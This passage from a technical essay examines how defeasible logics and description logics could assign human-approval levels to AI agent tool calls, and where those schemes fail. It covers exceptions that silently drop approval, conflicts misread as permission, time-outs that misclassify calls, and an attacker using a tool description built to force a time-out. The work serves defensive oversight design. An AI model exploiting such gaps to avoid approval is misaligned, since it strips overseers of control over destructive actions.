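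Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, tried to identify when that happens. Based on informal conversations, mostly with academics, they judged that people would accept the floating conclusion in four of ten examples and reject it in six. They propose accepting a floating conclusion unless there is a reason not to, and give two such reasons: the conflict undermines the sources themselves, as with the witnesses, or a compromise is possible. If Mary's husband lives in Toronto and she works in Vancouver, she probably lives in one of the two. But if Carol's husband works in Alexandria, Virginia, and she works in College Park, Maryland, they may well live in Washington, between the two.

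The floating conclusion about purge_old_backups is sound by these tests. A compromise has little room, because either someone can restore the backups or nobody can, and if only some are recoverable, both reasons for approval apply. The conflict also does not discredit the sources, since deletions in general can be permanent even though this store keeps versions. The conclusion about the archive fails because the monitors may share a fault.

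Whether to accept a floating conclusion also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Horty discusses the objection that if the deposit were one dollar, many people would pay it on the strength of the two letters. He replies that accepting this objection would mean sorting conclusions into more than two categories, according to how well supported they are. That would be a major change for a logic but not for an oversight system, which already has to weigh the consequences of errors. Wrongly requiring approval takes a few seconds of a reviewer's time, while wrongly skipping it could destroy the archive. An oversight system should therefore accept floating conclusions that call for approval fairly freely, but accept those that remove approval only when someone has checked that the possibilities are exhaustive. Running the deletion at level 1 isn't a safe compromise, because reviewing it later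 won't bring back the only copy.

Even distrust of the sources isn't a good reason to drop an approval requirement. Suppose a tool's description suggests that it deletes a table, while its code suggests that it sends the table to a supplier. Either action would need approval. Both suggestions may be wrong, and the tool may only compress the table, but a person should still check the tool before it runs because nobody knows what it does.

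German and Dutch law differ on a similar question. Schuster and colleagues describe a man found by police with stolen jewellery who must have committed one of two crimes, stealing it or buying stolen goods. A German court can convict him of the crime with the lesser penalty, while a Dutch court needs evidence of which one he committed. The Dutch rule protects defendants from punishment on uncertain grounds. An agent that has to wait for approval needs no such protection, so an oversight system can require approval even when it doesn't know which of two reasons for approval applies.

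### No conclusion is not permission

The worst mistake an oversight system can make with a sceptical reasoner is to treat the lack of a conclusion as permission. A simple programming error can cause this. Suppose the program checks whether the taxonomy implies that a call needs approval, and runs the call unless the answer is yes. A sceptical reasoner reaches no conclusion about purge_old_backups in the original diamond, so the program deletes the backups without approval.

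To prevent this, the system has to distinguish between true, false, both and neither. These are the four values of a logic by the philosopher Nuel Belnap, which Touretzky and colleagues found adequate for networks without exceptions.

| What the taxonomy supports | Example | What the reasoner should report |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only | Dropping a table of customer orders | Level 2 |
| No approval only | Clearing a build cache | Level 0 |
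| Both | Purging old backups | A conflict, with both paths |
| Neither | Starting a cloud server | That no rule applies |

A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion for either of the last two rows, but they need different fixes. Someone has to add a class for the cloud server, whereas the purge requires someone to decide whether deletion or maintenance matters more. They can record that decision on a new class for jobs that are both. Until then, a separate rule can set the level, for example by taking the strictest one or following a list of priorities, but only if the reasoner reports the conflict.

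The reasoner should report conflicts about every attribute that could affect the oversight level, even if the level itself looks settled. In the cascaded example, ambiguity blocking found a conflict about irreversibility but still returned "no approval needed", so a program that checked only NeedsApproval would miss the conflict.

Stein's formulas could make such a report more useful to a reviewer. In the cascaded example, the formula for NeedsApproval would show that the purge can need approval only if it is irreversible. The reviewer would then know to check whether the store keeps versions of backup files. If it does, the conflict disappears and the purge can run; otherwise, the reviewer still has to decide whether routine maintenance may permanently delete backups without approval.

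## How far an exception reaches

A taxonomy without unresolved conflicts can still assign wrong levels if an override changes more than its author intended. The override can cancel other defaults that the subclass should have kept, or apply to subclasses added later that its author never considered.

To show how an override can cancel too much, the example taxonomy needs a second default on DeleteData. Suppose the organisation also notifies the owner of the data whenever an agent deletes something. There are then four statements:

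- **S (strict):** every deletion of temporary files is a deletion of data.
- **D1 (default):** deletions of data need approval.
- **D2 (default):** deletions of data trigger a notice to the owner.
- **D3 (default):** deletions of temporary files don't need approval.

D3 should override D1 but not D2. The owner may still want to know that a cache was cleared, for example because the next job will run slowly while it rebuilds the files. Inheritance networks give this result because they evaluate the paths to each property separately. But Casini and Straccia (2013) point out in *Defeasible Inheritance-Based Description Logics* that the standard network systems lack some desirable logical properties. One is cautious monotony, which means that adding one of a system's conclusions to its premises shouldn't remove any of its other conclusions.

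### Ranking classes by how exceptional they are

Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, proposed a method with these properties, called rational closure. It ranks classes by how exceptional they are and, for each class, keeps only the defaults that are at least as exceptional. In Casini and Straccia's version, a program needs only ordinary logic to compute it:

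1. Read every default as though it had no exceptions. Call this set E₀.
2. Find the exceptional classes, which are those that could then have no members. DeleteTemporaryFiles is exceptional because D1 would require approval for its members and D3 would rule it out. DeleteData isn't, because a deletion of other files can satisfy all three defaults.
3. Give rank 0 to the defaults on classes that aren't exceptional, which are D1 and D2. Put the rest in a smaller set, E₁, and repeat step 2. E₁ contains only D3, and DeleteTemporaryFiles can have members under D3 alone, so D3 gets rank 1 and the ranking ends.
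4. To answer a question about a class, take the first of the sets E₀, E₁ and so on under which the class can have members. Accept whatever follows from that set and the strict statements.

| Class | Defaults available | Approval | Notice to owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeleteData | D1, D2, D3 | Needed | Sent |
| DeleteTemporaryFiles | D3 | Not needed | No conclusion |

The notice disappears although nothing contradicts it, because D2 has the same rank as D1 and the method discards a whole rank at once. Giordano and Gliozzi (2018), in *Reasoning about exceptions in ontologies*, note that the computer scientist Judea Pearl called this fault the blocking of property inheritance, and that it is an instance of what other researchers call the drowning problem. *A Polynomial Time Subsumption Algorithm for Nominal Safe ELO⊥ under Rational Closure* (2018) gives an example from biology. Vertebrates'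 red blood cells normally have a nucleus and a membrane, but mammals' have no nucleus. Rational closure then can't conclude that mammals' red blood cells have a membrane.

If a program sends notices only when the taxonomy implies them, the owner gets no notice. The more safeguards DeleteData has, the more this override removes. An organisation that also limited deletions to 100 files per call would lose that limit for temporary files, although D3 was meant only to spare reviewers a prompt.

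An override that raises the oversight level causes the same problem. ReadPersonalRecords is an exception among reads because it needs approval, so it would lose an unrelated safeguard that ReadData sets by default, such as masking passwords in the results.

The loss extends to other superclasses. In an example from Casini and Straccia, a red fish is both a fish and a pet, but unlike most pets it doesn't play with children. Under rational closure, the red fish counts as exceptional in every respect, so we can't infer that it has gills. A nightly job that clears caches belongs to both DeleteTemporaryFiles and MaintenanceJob, and it would similarly lose a MaintenanceJob default such as "run only outside office hours" because of a conflict about approving deletions.

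### Ranking only the relevant defaults

Lehmann's lexicographic closure, an early repair, keeps as many defaults as it can and gives priority to more specific ones. It would keep the notice. But Giordano and Gliozzi show that it also settles conflicts between defaults of equal rank by counting them. Suppose one rule is that maintenance jobs need no approval and write a report, and another is that they need no approval and run at night. For a purge of old backups, these two rules would override the single rule that deletions need approval. *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) examines a variant that doesn't count defaults, and shows that it loses one of the logical properties that made rational closure attractive.

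Casini and Straccia instead apply the ranking to one question at a time. They draw the taxonomy as a network. For each pair of a class and a property, they collect only the defaults on some route from the class to the property, and rank those alone. If the property follows, they add it to the class as a new default. Once they have done this for every pair, they compute the ordinary rational closure of the enlarged set. The example works out as follows:

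1. **DeleteTemporaryFiles and the notice.** The only route runs through DeleteData and uses only D2. D2 alone doesn't make DeleteTemporaryFiles exceptional, so the notice follows. The program adds D4, "deletions of temporary files trigger a notice".
2. **DeleteTemporaryFiles and approval.** One route uses D1 and the other uses D3. Together they make DeleteTemporaryFiles exceptional, so the program drops D1 and keeps D3.
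3. **The final ranking.** D1 and D2 have rank 0, while D3 and D4 have rank 1. DeleteTemporaryFiles still loses D2, but D4 now has the same effect. Clearing a cache needs no approval, and the owner gets a notice.

Casini and Straccia's method also avoids the mistake in the purge_old_backups example, where ambiguity blocking removed the need for approval because of a disputed suggestion that the purge was reversible. Their method propagates ambiguity, so it would reach no conclusion about approval in that example.

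Casini and Straccia acknowledge the objection that the procedure as a whole has no semantics, or account of what its conclusions mean that doesn't depend on the procedure itself. They have a semantics for each ranking, but not for the step that selects the relevant defaults. An auditor who doubts a level can therefore rerun the procedure, but can't check the result against an independent standard.

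The result also depends on how people word the rules. According to *A Polynomial Time Subsumption Algorithm for Nominal Safe ELO⊥ under Rational Closure*, the 2018 paper with the red blood cell example, rational closure gives the same answers for equivalent sets of rules, but no known extension of it does. Suppose an engineer merges D1 and D2 into a single rule, "deletions of data need approval and trigger a notice". The meaning is the same, but D3 now conflicts with the whole merged rule, so the exception removes the notice as well as the approval. Anyone who uses this method should therefore write each safeguard as a separate rule.

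Another drawback is that the method doesn't flag conflicts between rules that it can't resolve. Casini and Straccia test it on the Nixon diamond and get no conclusion, which is the sceptical answer they want, but the output doesn't include a warning that two rules conflict.

### Normal members and visible conflicts

*Defeasible reasoning in Description Logics* (Bonatti, Petrova and Sauro, 2020) describes DLᴺ, a family of description logics that makes such conflicts visible. For every class C, DLᴺ has a normality concept, NC, which stands for the normal members of C. Defaults have priorities, and in the usual version a default on a more specific class has higher priority. To work out what holds for the normal members of a class, a program starts with the strict statements and goes through the defaults from highest to lowest priority. It accepts each default unless adding it to the strict statements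 and the higher-priority defaults already accepted would leave the class with no normal members.

For the normal members of DeleteTemporaryFiles, this takes three steps:

1. D3 has the highest priority because DeleteTemporaryFiles is the more specific class. The program accepts it, so no approval is needed.
2. D1 contradicts D3, so the program discards it.
3. D2 contradicts nothing, so the program accepts it and the owner gets a notice.

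Bonatti and colleagues illustrate this with people whose heart is on the right side of the chest. These people are exceptions to the default about where the heart is, but they still inherit the default that humans have a nose.

Suppose the purge of old backups is a class, PurgeOldBackups, under both DeleteData and MaintenanceJob. The program checks each default only against those with higher priority. Neither superclass's default about approval has priority over the other, so the program accepts both. These defaults contradict each other, so the class can have no normal members. Bonatti and colleagues call this an inconsistent prototype and treat it as an error for the taxonomy's author to fix, usually by adding a default to the class itself. The other classes keep working in the meantime.

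| Question | Rational closure | Casini and Straccia | DLᴺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does deleting temporary files need approval? | No | No | No |
| Does it trigger a notice? | No conclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Does purging old backups need approval? | No conclusion | No conclusion | Conflict for the author to fix |
| Does purging trigger a notice? | No conclusion | Yes | No usable answer until the author fixes the conflict |

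The case for making conflicts visible is especially strong in access control, which resembles oversight. *Optimizing the computation of overriding* (Bonatti, Petrova and Sauro, 2015) describes project coordinators who are both administrative staff, who may normally sign payments, and research staff, who normally may not. If the logic reaches no conclusion and doesn't report the conflict, nobody learns that a decision is missing. A system that permits whatever no rule forbids will then let coordinators sign, while one that forbids whatever no rule permits will stop them, even if the organisation wants them to sign.

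In DLᴺ, if a class has no normal members, every statement about its normal members is true, including "they don't need approval". A program that looks only for that conclusion would find it for PurgeOldBackups and delete the backups without approval. To prevent this, the program has to check for an inconsistent prototype before it reads off the oversight level.

Someone also has to resolve each conflict, and DLᴺ can find conflicts in advance only for classes that exist in the taxonomy. If an agent makes a call that belongs to a new combination of classes, any conflict appears while the agent is waiting. Giordano and Gliozzi's alternative removes conflicts silently, but it also discards every other default of the same rank or lower, so the purge would lose its notice to the owner as well.

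Whoever writes a taxonomy also has to choose how to set priorities. Among the options Bonatti and colleagues compare, one uses only strict statements to determine which class is more specific, and another uses the ranks from rational closure, which also take default links into account. Suppose ClearCache is given level 2 and has only a default link to DeleteTemporaryFiles. If only strict statements count, ClearCache doesn't count as more specific than DeleteTemporaryFiles, and the taxonomy's writer has to settle the conflict between levels 2 and 0. If ranks count, level 2 automatically overrides level 0. Ranks settle more conflicts, but adding a default can then change priorities elsewhere, which makes the effects of an edit harder to predict.

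DLᴺ also doesn't treat a particular call as a normal member of its class by default. Even if clear_build_cache is in DeleteTemporaryFiles, the system can't infer level 0 until a person or program declares the call normal. This is extra work, but it gives the system an obvious point to check what the command would delete.

DLᴺ doesn't always satisfy properties such as cautious monotony, because each class can have its own standard of normality. Bonatti and colleagues report that these properties hold for normal members of a class if the taxonomy has no unresolved conflicts and normality concepts appear only in questions, not in the taxonomy's statements. The example taxonomy can easily meet both conditions, so this limitation matters little here. DLᴺ seems the better fit for oversight because it makes conflicts visible, so someone can correct the taxonomy.

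### When later subclasses inherit an exception

Neither repair stops an exception from spreading too far. Suppose a data team adds a class called DeleteScratchFiles. Scratch files hold working data that a job can't fit in memory. They are in the temporary folder, so the team makes the class a subclass of DeleteTemporaryFiles and records no level for it. But while a job is running, its scratch files hold the only copy of its state.

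DeleteScratchFiles inherits level 0, and an agent that tidies the folder could destroy a week of computation before anyone notices. Rational closure, the Casini and Straccia method and DLᴺ all assign this level without a warning, because D3 overrides D1 for the new class just as it does for DeleteTemporaryFiles, leaving no conflict to report.

All three methods are working as designed. In an example from Giordano and Gliozzi, students normally don't pay taxes but working students normally do. Rational closure concludes that Italian working students pay taxes too, because nothing suggests that being Italian makes a difference. This is reasonable, since a system that dropped its conclusions whenever a detail was added would be useless. But the system can't distinguish a detail that makes no difference from one that nobody has considered, so it treats "holds the only copy" the same way as "Italian"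 until someone records why holding the only copy matters.

The usual argument for specificity, that the more specific value comes from someone better informed, doesn't support the inherited level either. D3's author wrote it before DeleteScratchFiles existed, so D3 reflects no more knowledge of scratch files than D1 does. Keeping D2 doesn't help much, because a notice that arrives after the deletion can't restore the job's state.

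A strict definition can catch the mistake if someone records the relevant fact. Under the definition used for placement, DeleteTemporaryFiles covers only data that software can regenerate. If the data team puts DeleteScratchFiles under it but records that software can't regenerate scratch files, nothing can belong to DeleteScratchFiles, and an ordinary description-logic reasoner will report the error. If the team records nothing about regeneration, the reasoner will infer from the placement that software can regenerate scratch files.

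### Exceptions for classes, named members and conditions

How far an exception spreads depends on how its author describes what it covers. D3 could have been written in any of three ways.

| What the exception covers | Example | Effect on DeleteScratchFiles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class | Deletions of temporary files need no approval | Level 0 | Later subclasses inherit it |
| Named members | clear_build_cache and clear_thumbnail_cache need no approval | Level 2 | Each new harmless tool needs its own entry |
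| A condition | Deletions need no approval if software can regenerate the data and no running job is using it | Level 2 | Something has to check the condition |

An exception for a class covers tools that nobody has written yet, which is also why it reaches scratch files.

An exception that names the members it covers does not reach any others. Some description logics support exceptions for individuals, and *Reasoning on DL-Lite_R with Defeasibility in ASP* (2021) describes one that avoids inheritance blocking by handling inheritance for each member separately. But a list of names grows with the number of tools, and an entry stays in force after an update changes what the tool does. A named tool is also a class of calls, so an exception for a shell would cover every command an agent might run in it.

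Defaults about named members can also interact. Casini and Straccia treat each individual as typical as far as the known facts allow, and the result can depend on which individual the program processes first. Suppose one call clears a cache, another archives records, and both act on the same file. Software can normally regenerate files that cache-clearing calls act on, but not files that archiving calls act on. The program will infer that software can regenerate the file if it processes the cache-clearing call first, and that software can't if it processes the archiving call first. The cautious solution is to accept only conclusions that hold in every order. Casini and Straccia expect that most real collections of facts will give the same result in any order.

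A stated condition can cover new tools without covering every new subclass. In Bonatti and colleagues' example of countries with compulsory military service, male citizens normally have military training, and those with training are normally reservists. Boys are male citizens without training, so the default about reservists doesn't apply to them and nobody has to write an exception. Similarly, the condition in the table is false for scratch files while their job is running, so D1 applies and a person has to approve the deletion. D1 also applies if nobody knows whether the condition is true. A missing fact then causes an unnecessary prompt, whereas with the exception for a class it could cause the loss of the job's state.

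This protection fails if the condition can be true by default. In the military example, adult men count as trained because men normally are, without anyone checking their records. If someone adds the default "software can normally regenerate temporary files, and no job is using them", DeleteScratchFiles meets the condition and gets level 0 again. The program should therefore check the condition when the agent makes the call, for example by querying the operating system for files in use. Even this check can miss a file that a job has closed between two writes.

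For the most serious harms, the author can add a strict rule, which no exception can override. In another access policy from Bonatti and colleagues, users normally can't read confidential files and staff normally can, but a strict rule denies blacklisted users all access. An oversight taxonomy could strictly require approval for deleting the only copy of a running job's state. But the rule applies only if the description of the call includes the fact that the files are the only copy. If the data team left that out when it added DeleteScratchFiles, the class would still have level 0.

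## What it costs to compute the answer

A fuller description of a call lets a taxonomy catch more mistakes, but it can also make the call's level much slower to compute. If the computation takes minutes, the agent has to wait or act without an answer.

A program runs in polynomial time if it never takes more steps than some fixed power of the size of its input, such as n² for a taxonomy with n links. Doubling the number of links then only quadruples the limit on steps. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time program for it would also yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as fitting lessons into a school timetable. Nobody has found a polynomial-time program for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers think none exists.

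Nebel (1994), in *Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the difference with a computer that becomes a million times faster. A program that needs n² steps can then handle inputs 1,000 times as large in the same time, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps can handle only 20 more items.

### Passing properties down or building arguments up

*The Tractability of Path-Based Inheritance* (Selman and Levesque, 1989) analyses eight definitions of inheritance. They differ in whether preemption is on-path or off-path, whether the reasoning is sceptical or credulous, and whether the program passes properties down from superclasses or builds arguments upward from the call. The four downward definitions are NP-hard and the four upward ones take polynomial time, whichever of the other options they use. The downward definitions are NP-hard even for taxonomies with no loops and no unresolved conflicts, so removing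 every Nixon diamond wouldn't avoid the problem.

Downward inheritance is also called coupled because it ties a call's conclusions to those of its classes. A path counts only if every stretch of it would also count by itself. For example, if a call inherits level 2 through PatientExport, PatientExport must inherit level 2 as well. Upward inheritance, called decoupled, uses the earlier procedure for accepting paths, which requires only that the program has already accepted everything before the last link.

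The proof that coupled inheritance is NP-hard starts from a puzzle about routes. You have a map of one-way roads, a start, a destination and a list of forbidden pairs of towns. Is there a route that never visits both towns of any pair? The difficulty is that a choice at one junction can rule out a town much further on, and 30 junctions with two exits each allow more than a billion routes. In outline, the puzzle becomes a question about a taxonomy as follows:

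1. Turn each town into a class and each road into a positive link.
2. For each forbidden pair, add a negative link from the earlier town to the later one.
3. Ask whether the start inherits the destination.

Coupled inheritance rejects any path through both towns of a forbidden pair, because the stretch between them contradicts the negative link. The start can therefore inherit the destination only along a route that avoids every forbidden pair, so a fast program for coupled inheritance would also solve the puzzle quickly. The full proof must also keep the taxonomy unambiguous. Vogel and Popowich point out that the proof relies on a link that Boutilier's system would treat as redundant, so it may not apply to that system.

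An upward program can work mostly from a record of which classes the call belongs to. It avoids the puzzle because it doesn't have to check every stretch of every route.

In return, an upward program can reach a different conclusion for a call than for its class. Suppose PurgeOldBackups is a class under both DeleteData and MaintenanceJob, so it inherits level 2 from the first and a conflicting level 0 from the second. An engineer starts one such purge by hand after a disk alert, and the taxonomy records that this call isn't routine maintenance. An upward program gives the call level 2, because the only argument for level 0 runs through MaintenanceJob. A sceptical coupled program reaches no conclusion about the call, because its only parent class, PurgeOldBackups, has no conclusion to pass down.

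The upward answer is better here because the call differs from its class in a way that matters. But a credulous upward program can also give a call a different answer from its class for no good reason, by resolving the same conflict one way for the class and the other way for the call. A sceptical program leaves such conflicts unresolved, so it is safer for oversight.

The polynomial result is also limited to the conclusions of one extension, which affects floating conclusions. Nebel explains that it doesn't carry over to finding what holds in every extension, because there may be exponentially many of them. Vogel and Popowich report a proof by Kautz and Selman that this task is co-NP-complete with off-path preemption. For practical purposes, a co-NP-complete problem is as hard as an NP-hard one, because a fast program for either would give a fast program for all NP problems.

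Vogel and Popowich find this hard to reconcile with Lynn Andrea Stein's method, which is supposed to do the same task in polynomial time with on-path preemption. Selman and Levesque had conjectured that any reasonable form of preemption would make the task intractable. Stein's method may compute something slightly different, since Schlechta and Makinson found a network where it misses a conclusion that all extensions share.

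A single call may have few enough extensions to list. Three independent conflicts produce eight extensions, which a program can check one by one, but twenty conflicts produce about a million.

### What descriptions may say

Placement by description also takes computation, because the program has to decide whether one description falls under another. Small changes in what descriptions are allowed to contain can make this far harder.

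*The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) compares two languages that differ by one feature. The smaller one, FL⁻, can join conditions with "and", state that a call deletes something, and state that everything it deletes is temporary. Comparing two FL⁻ descriptions of length n takes on the order of n² steps. The larger one, FL, can also restrict which items a statement covers, as in "every shared file it deletes is temporary". This addition makes the comparison co-NP-complete.

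The result is surprising because neither language has a word for "not" or "or", but narrowing has the effect of both. "Every shared file it deletes is temporary" means that each file it deletes is either not shared or temporary. Brachman and Levesque called the sudden change a "computational cliff" and warned designers not to trust their intuitions about where it lies. Other additions to FL⁻ that looked no less dangerous, such as "at least three children", did not cause such a change.

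Named definitions can also make comparison harder to compute. *Pushing the EL Envelope* (Baader, Brandt and Lutz, 2005) cites Nebel's 1990 proof that comparison in FL₀, a language with only "and" and "all", becomes co-NP-hard once definitions can use names defined elsewhere. Short definitions can stand for very long descriptions. If there are 20 definitions and each after the first mentions the previous one twice, writing out the last in full takes more than half a million copies of the first. People who write oversight taxonomies are unlikely to nest definitions like this, so Nebel's result matters less in practice than the sharp jump in difficulty in FL.

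Baader and colleagues instead replaced "all" with "some". Their language, EL++, belongs to the EL family and is the basis of OWL 2 EL, a restricted version of OWL 2, the web's standard ontology language. In *Attributive concept descriptions with complements*, Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka (1991) studied ALC, which allows unrestricted use of "or" and "not". The table also includes full OWL 2, with the computational complexity that Bonatti and colleagues give. In the table, a general rule is a strict statement whose condition can be a whole description. An example is "anything that sends out a file containing personal data is a sensitive export".

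| Language | What a description may use | Worst-case cost | An oversight condition it can state |
|---|---|---|---|
| FL⁻ | "And", "all", "at least one" | Order of n² steps | Everything it deletes is temporary |
| FL | The same, with items narrowed by kind | co-NP-complete | Every shared file it deletes is temporary |
| FL₀ with named definitions | "And", "all", names defined elsewhere | co-NP-hard | Everything it deletes is a build product, as defined elsewhere |
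| EL++ with general rules | "And", "some", "nothing is both", exact values, "more than" | Polynomial | It sends out some file that contains personal data |
| ALC | "And", "or", "not", "some", "all" | PSPACE-complete, or EXPTIME-complete with general rules | It reads no personal data |
| Full OWL 2 | The same, with counting and other features | Up to nondeterministic doubly exponential time | It contacts at least two outside companies |

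A PSPACE-complete problem needs only polynomial memory, but every known method can take exponential time. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time method. Doubly exponential time has an exponential in its exponent.

### Writing oversight rules in a cheap language

EL++ can express many of the rules an organisation would want, such as "a payment above 200 dollars needs approval", "a call that touches more than 100 files needs approval" and "no read is a deletion". The difficult rules involve "either-or", "not", "all" and certain tests on numbers and text.

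An "either-or" in the conclusion of a rule takes a lot of computation. "Every clean-up job deletes either temporary files or archives" forces the program to consider both possibilities, and it may have to do so again for every item the rule applies to. Baader and colleagues proved that adding a single statement of this form to EL makes the problem EXPTIME-complete. An "either-or" in the condition doesn't cause this problem, because the rule can be split in two. "If a call deletes customer records or backups, it needs approval" means the same as one rule for customer records and another for backups.

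Negation has the same effect. Suppose a rule lets a read run at level 0 if it touches no personal data. To support "not" in full, the program has to handle the "either-or" statement that every read touches personal data or doesn't. EL++ allows an alternative that takes less computation. Someone defines a class ReadsNoPersonalData, states that nothing can be in both it and ReadPersonalRecords, and adds a read to it only after checking that the read touches no personal data. A read that nobody has checked belongs to neither class, so it can't get level 0 from this rule.

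For oversight, this is arguably better than full negation, because it requires evidence before lowering the level. But it can miss a conclusion that holds whether or not a condition is met. If one rule requires approval for exports with personal data and another requires it for exports without, then every export needs approval. A program that has only these two rules won't infer this for an export that hasn't been checked for personal data. Adding a general rule that all exports need approval fixes this.

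"All" is a bigger problem because the running example depends on it. Under the definition used for placement, DeleteTemporaryFiles covers actions that remove stored data, all of which software can regenerate. EL cannot express "all", and Baader and colleagues show that reasoning even in FL₀, which has "all" but little else, becomes EXPTIME-complete once general rules are allowed. A practical solution is to have ordinary code check each file the command would delete and then record a single fact, such as "every target is regenerable". The logic does not recheck that fact, so an error in the code puts the action in the wrong class.

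The same approach works for counting. "It contacts at least two outside companies" takes a lot of computation to handle in EL with general rules, but code can count the companies first, and the rule can then test whether the number is more than one.

EL++ allows tests such as "more than 100", but also allowing tests such as "at most 100" would make the computation take exponential time in the worst case. Every number passes one test or the other, so the program again has to consider alternatives. Allowing tests on both the beginning and the end of a piece of text causes a similar problem, because a file path that ends in some character must also begin with "a", or "b", or some other character. An organisation that wants rules for paths beginning with "/tmp" and names ending in ".log" should therefore run both tests in code.

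Haase and Lutz (2008) extended EL with features such as "at least" and negation of undefined class names. They found that reasoning stays polynomial if the taxonomy contains only definitions of named classes, even when the definitions are circular. With general rules, reasoning in the same extensions is EXPTIME-complete. An organisation that needs "not" could therefore use definitions to classify calls and keep its oversight rules in a separate program.

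### Adding exceptions

The computation described so far is for strict statements. Defaults can require more, because the program may also have to work out which defaults to keep.

Baader and Hollunder, in *Embedding Defaults into Terminological Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, combined a description logic with default logic, in which a program applies a default unless something contradicts it. The description logic alone was decidable, meaning that a program can always answer questions posed in it, so they had expected the combination to be more straightforward than it was. They later added priorities so that one default could override another.

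*Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (Rintanen, 1998) analyses the version with priorities, using simple true-or-false statements in place of a description logic. On standard assumptions, reasoning in this version is harder than NP-complete problems, and even a program that could solve those instantly would probably still need exponential time. Restricting the rules to simple "if-then" statements doesn't generally help, because each conflict between defaults can double the number of extensions.

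The computation is easier if somebody ranks every default above or below every other. Rintanen found many cases that can be solved in polynomial time with such a ranking and simple "if-then" rules. But specificity gives only a partial ranking, which leaves DeleteData and MaintenanceJob unordered, and partial rankings don't reduce the computation in a similar way. A complete ranking would also decide every conflict between unrelated classes in advance, including conflicts nobody has considered.

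Circumscription, another way to add defaults, finds all the best ways to resolve the conflicts and accepts only what holds in every one. Bonatti and colleagues report that this kind of defeasible reasoning takes significantly more computation, even in the description logics that are easiest to compute. Rational closure is an exception. It runs in polynomial time for EL with statements that nothing belongs to both of two classes, but it drops unrelated safeguards, such as the notice to the data's owner.

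DLᴺ, which keeps that notice, has the best combination of running time and behaviour. Bonatti and colleagues prove that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time when its defaults are added to EL++. The program makes one ordinary consistency check for each combination of a default and a class whose normal members it has to consider. The result holds only if the program can compare priorities quickly, which it can if they come from specificity.

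The claim that DLᴺ is no more complex than its base logic needs two qualifications. First, for full OWL 2, Bonatti and colleagues prove only that DLᴺ needs at most polynomially many calls to a program that answers questions in full OWL 2. Second, a polynomial number of checks can still be large. If a taxonomy has 3,000 classes and 500 defaults, and each check takes a millisecond, then checking one class against all the defaults takes half a second, and checking every class takes 25 minutes. That is acceptable for a job that runs when somebody edits the taxonomy, but half a second is a noticeable delay if the agent has to wait for it at every call.

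Bonatti and colleagues accept that polynomial time isn't enough in practice, and they reduce the work by discarding statements irrelevant to the question. This helps less when the knowledge base contains many facts about individuals, so an oversight system that records every call as an individual would lose some of the benefit.

Maher proves an even better limit in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, for a logic with strict rules, defaults and explicit priorities. The time to compute every conclusion grows only in proportion to the total size of the rules. The logic is propositional, so its rules are about particular things, and a general rule has to be copied for each case it covers. A program can easily copy 3,000 rules for one call, but a rule about any two of 1,000 files needs a million copies.

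Maher's theorem guarantees that a program can compute the logic's conclusions quickly, but it doesn't show that those conclusions are right for oversight. Maher's logic blocks ambiguity, so in the earlier example with the versioned store it gives purge_old_backups level 0, although it isn't clear whether anyone could undo the purge. The shortest-path method is also fast, but it gave an export of patient records level 0.

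### How much the worst case matters

Worst-case results can make an ordinary taxonomy look harder to compute with than it is. Nebel notes that calling exponential problems impractical assumes that the worst cases occur often enough to matter, which is usually but not always true. For example, interpreting the lines on a sketch map is NP-hard if a river can begin on a street, and easy if it can't. People who write taxonomies of agent actions are similarly unlikely to reproduce the puzzle of forbidden towns by accident.

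The size of the taxonomy is unlikely to be a problem for strict classification in the EL family. For each class, Baader and colleagues' algorithm keeps a list of the classes known to contain it, starting with little more than the class itself. If the list for clear_build_cache contains DeleteTemporaryFiles, and a rule puts DeleteTemporaryFiles under DeleteData, the algorithm adds DeleteData. It continues until no rule adds anything. With 3,000 classes, the lists can hold at most about 9 million entries in total, and the algorithm never has to remove one. It also keeps similar lists for relations such as "deletes". *Consequence-based Reasoning for Lightweight Description Logics* (Klinov and Parsia, 2013) reports that Yevgeny Kazakov's program classified the full version of GALEN, a medical ontology, in a few seconds in 2009. Current software should easily handle a few thousand kinds of agent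 action.

A system can also do much of this work before the agent starts. The algorithm finds the relationships between all pairs of classes in one run, so the system can classify its taxonomy and registered tools when it loads, compute a level for each class, and store the levels in a table. When the agent makes a call, the system checks the arguments and looks up the level.

The system needs a fresh computation for any call that has its own exception or belongs to a combination of classes missing from the table of stored levels. Storing every combination isn't practical, since 3,000 classes already form about 4.5 million pairs. The system can instead compute the level when a combination first occurs and store it for later calls.

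The table can also go out of date. If a security team raises the level of ReadData at noon and the system rebuilds its table at midnight, reads run at the old level for twelve hours. Adding a strict statement is relatively easy because the program can continue from its existing lists. Withdrawing a conclusion takes more computation, and defaults make that necessary more often because a new exception can cancel stored conclusions. For a small taxonomy, it is simpler to recompute everything after each edit and not use the old table until that finishes.

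Some methods remain intractable even with precomputation. Touretzky proposed conditioning a network in advance so that a fast search like NETL's would give correct answers. Selman and Levesque showed that the conditioning itself is intractable, so the method only moves the worst case to an earlier stage.

If a computation runs too long, the system has to stop it, and the time-out can cause a misclassification. If the program stops while it is still extending the lists of superclasses, every entry so far is correct, but some are missing. For example, if the list for a query tool contains ReadData but not yet ReadPersonalRecords, a program that treats the list as complete will run the query at level 0.

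DLᴺ can fail differently because it considers the highest-priority defaults first. For deletions of temporary files, it accepts the exception that removes the need for approval before it considers the notice to the owner. A time-out between these steps would keep the exception but omit the notice. More generally, an interrupted run is likely to contain the specific exceptions but lack the general protections, whereas the reverse would be better for oversight.

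The program should therefore report "not finished", "no rule applies" and "two rules conflict" as separate results, because the first calls for more time, the second for a new class and the third for a person's decision.

Attackers may also try to cause time-outs. Someone could publish a tool with a deliberately complicated description that keeps a slow reasoner running until the system gives up, and would benefit if the system then allowed the call. Using a language with polynomial-time reasoning and limiting the length of descriptions makes this much harder.

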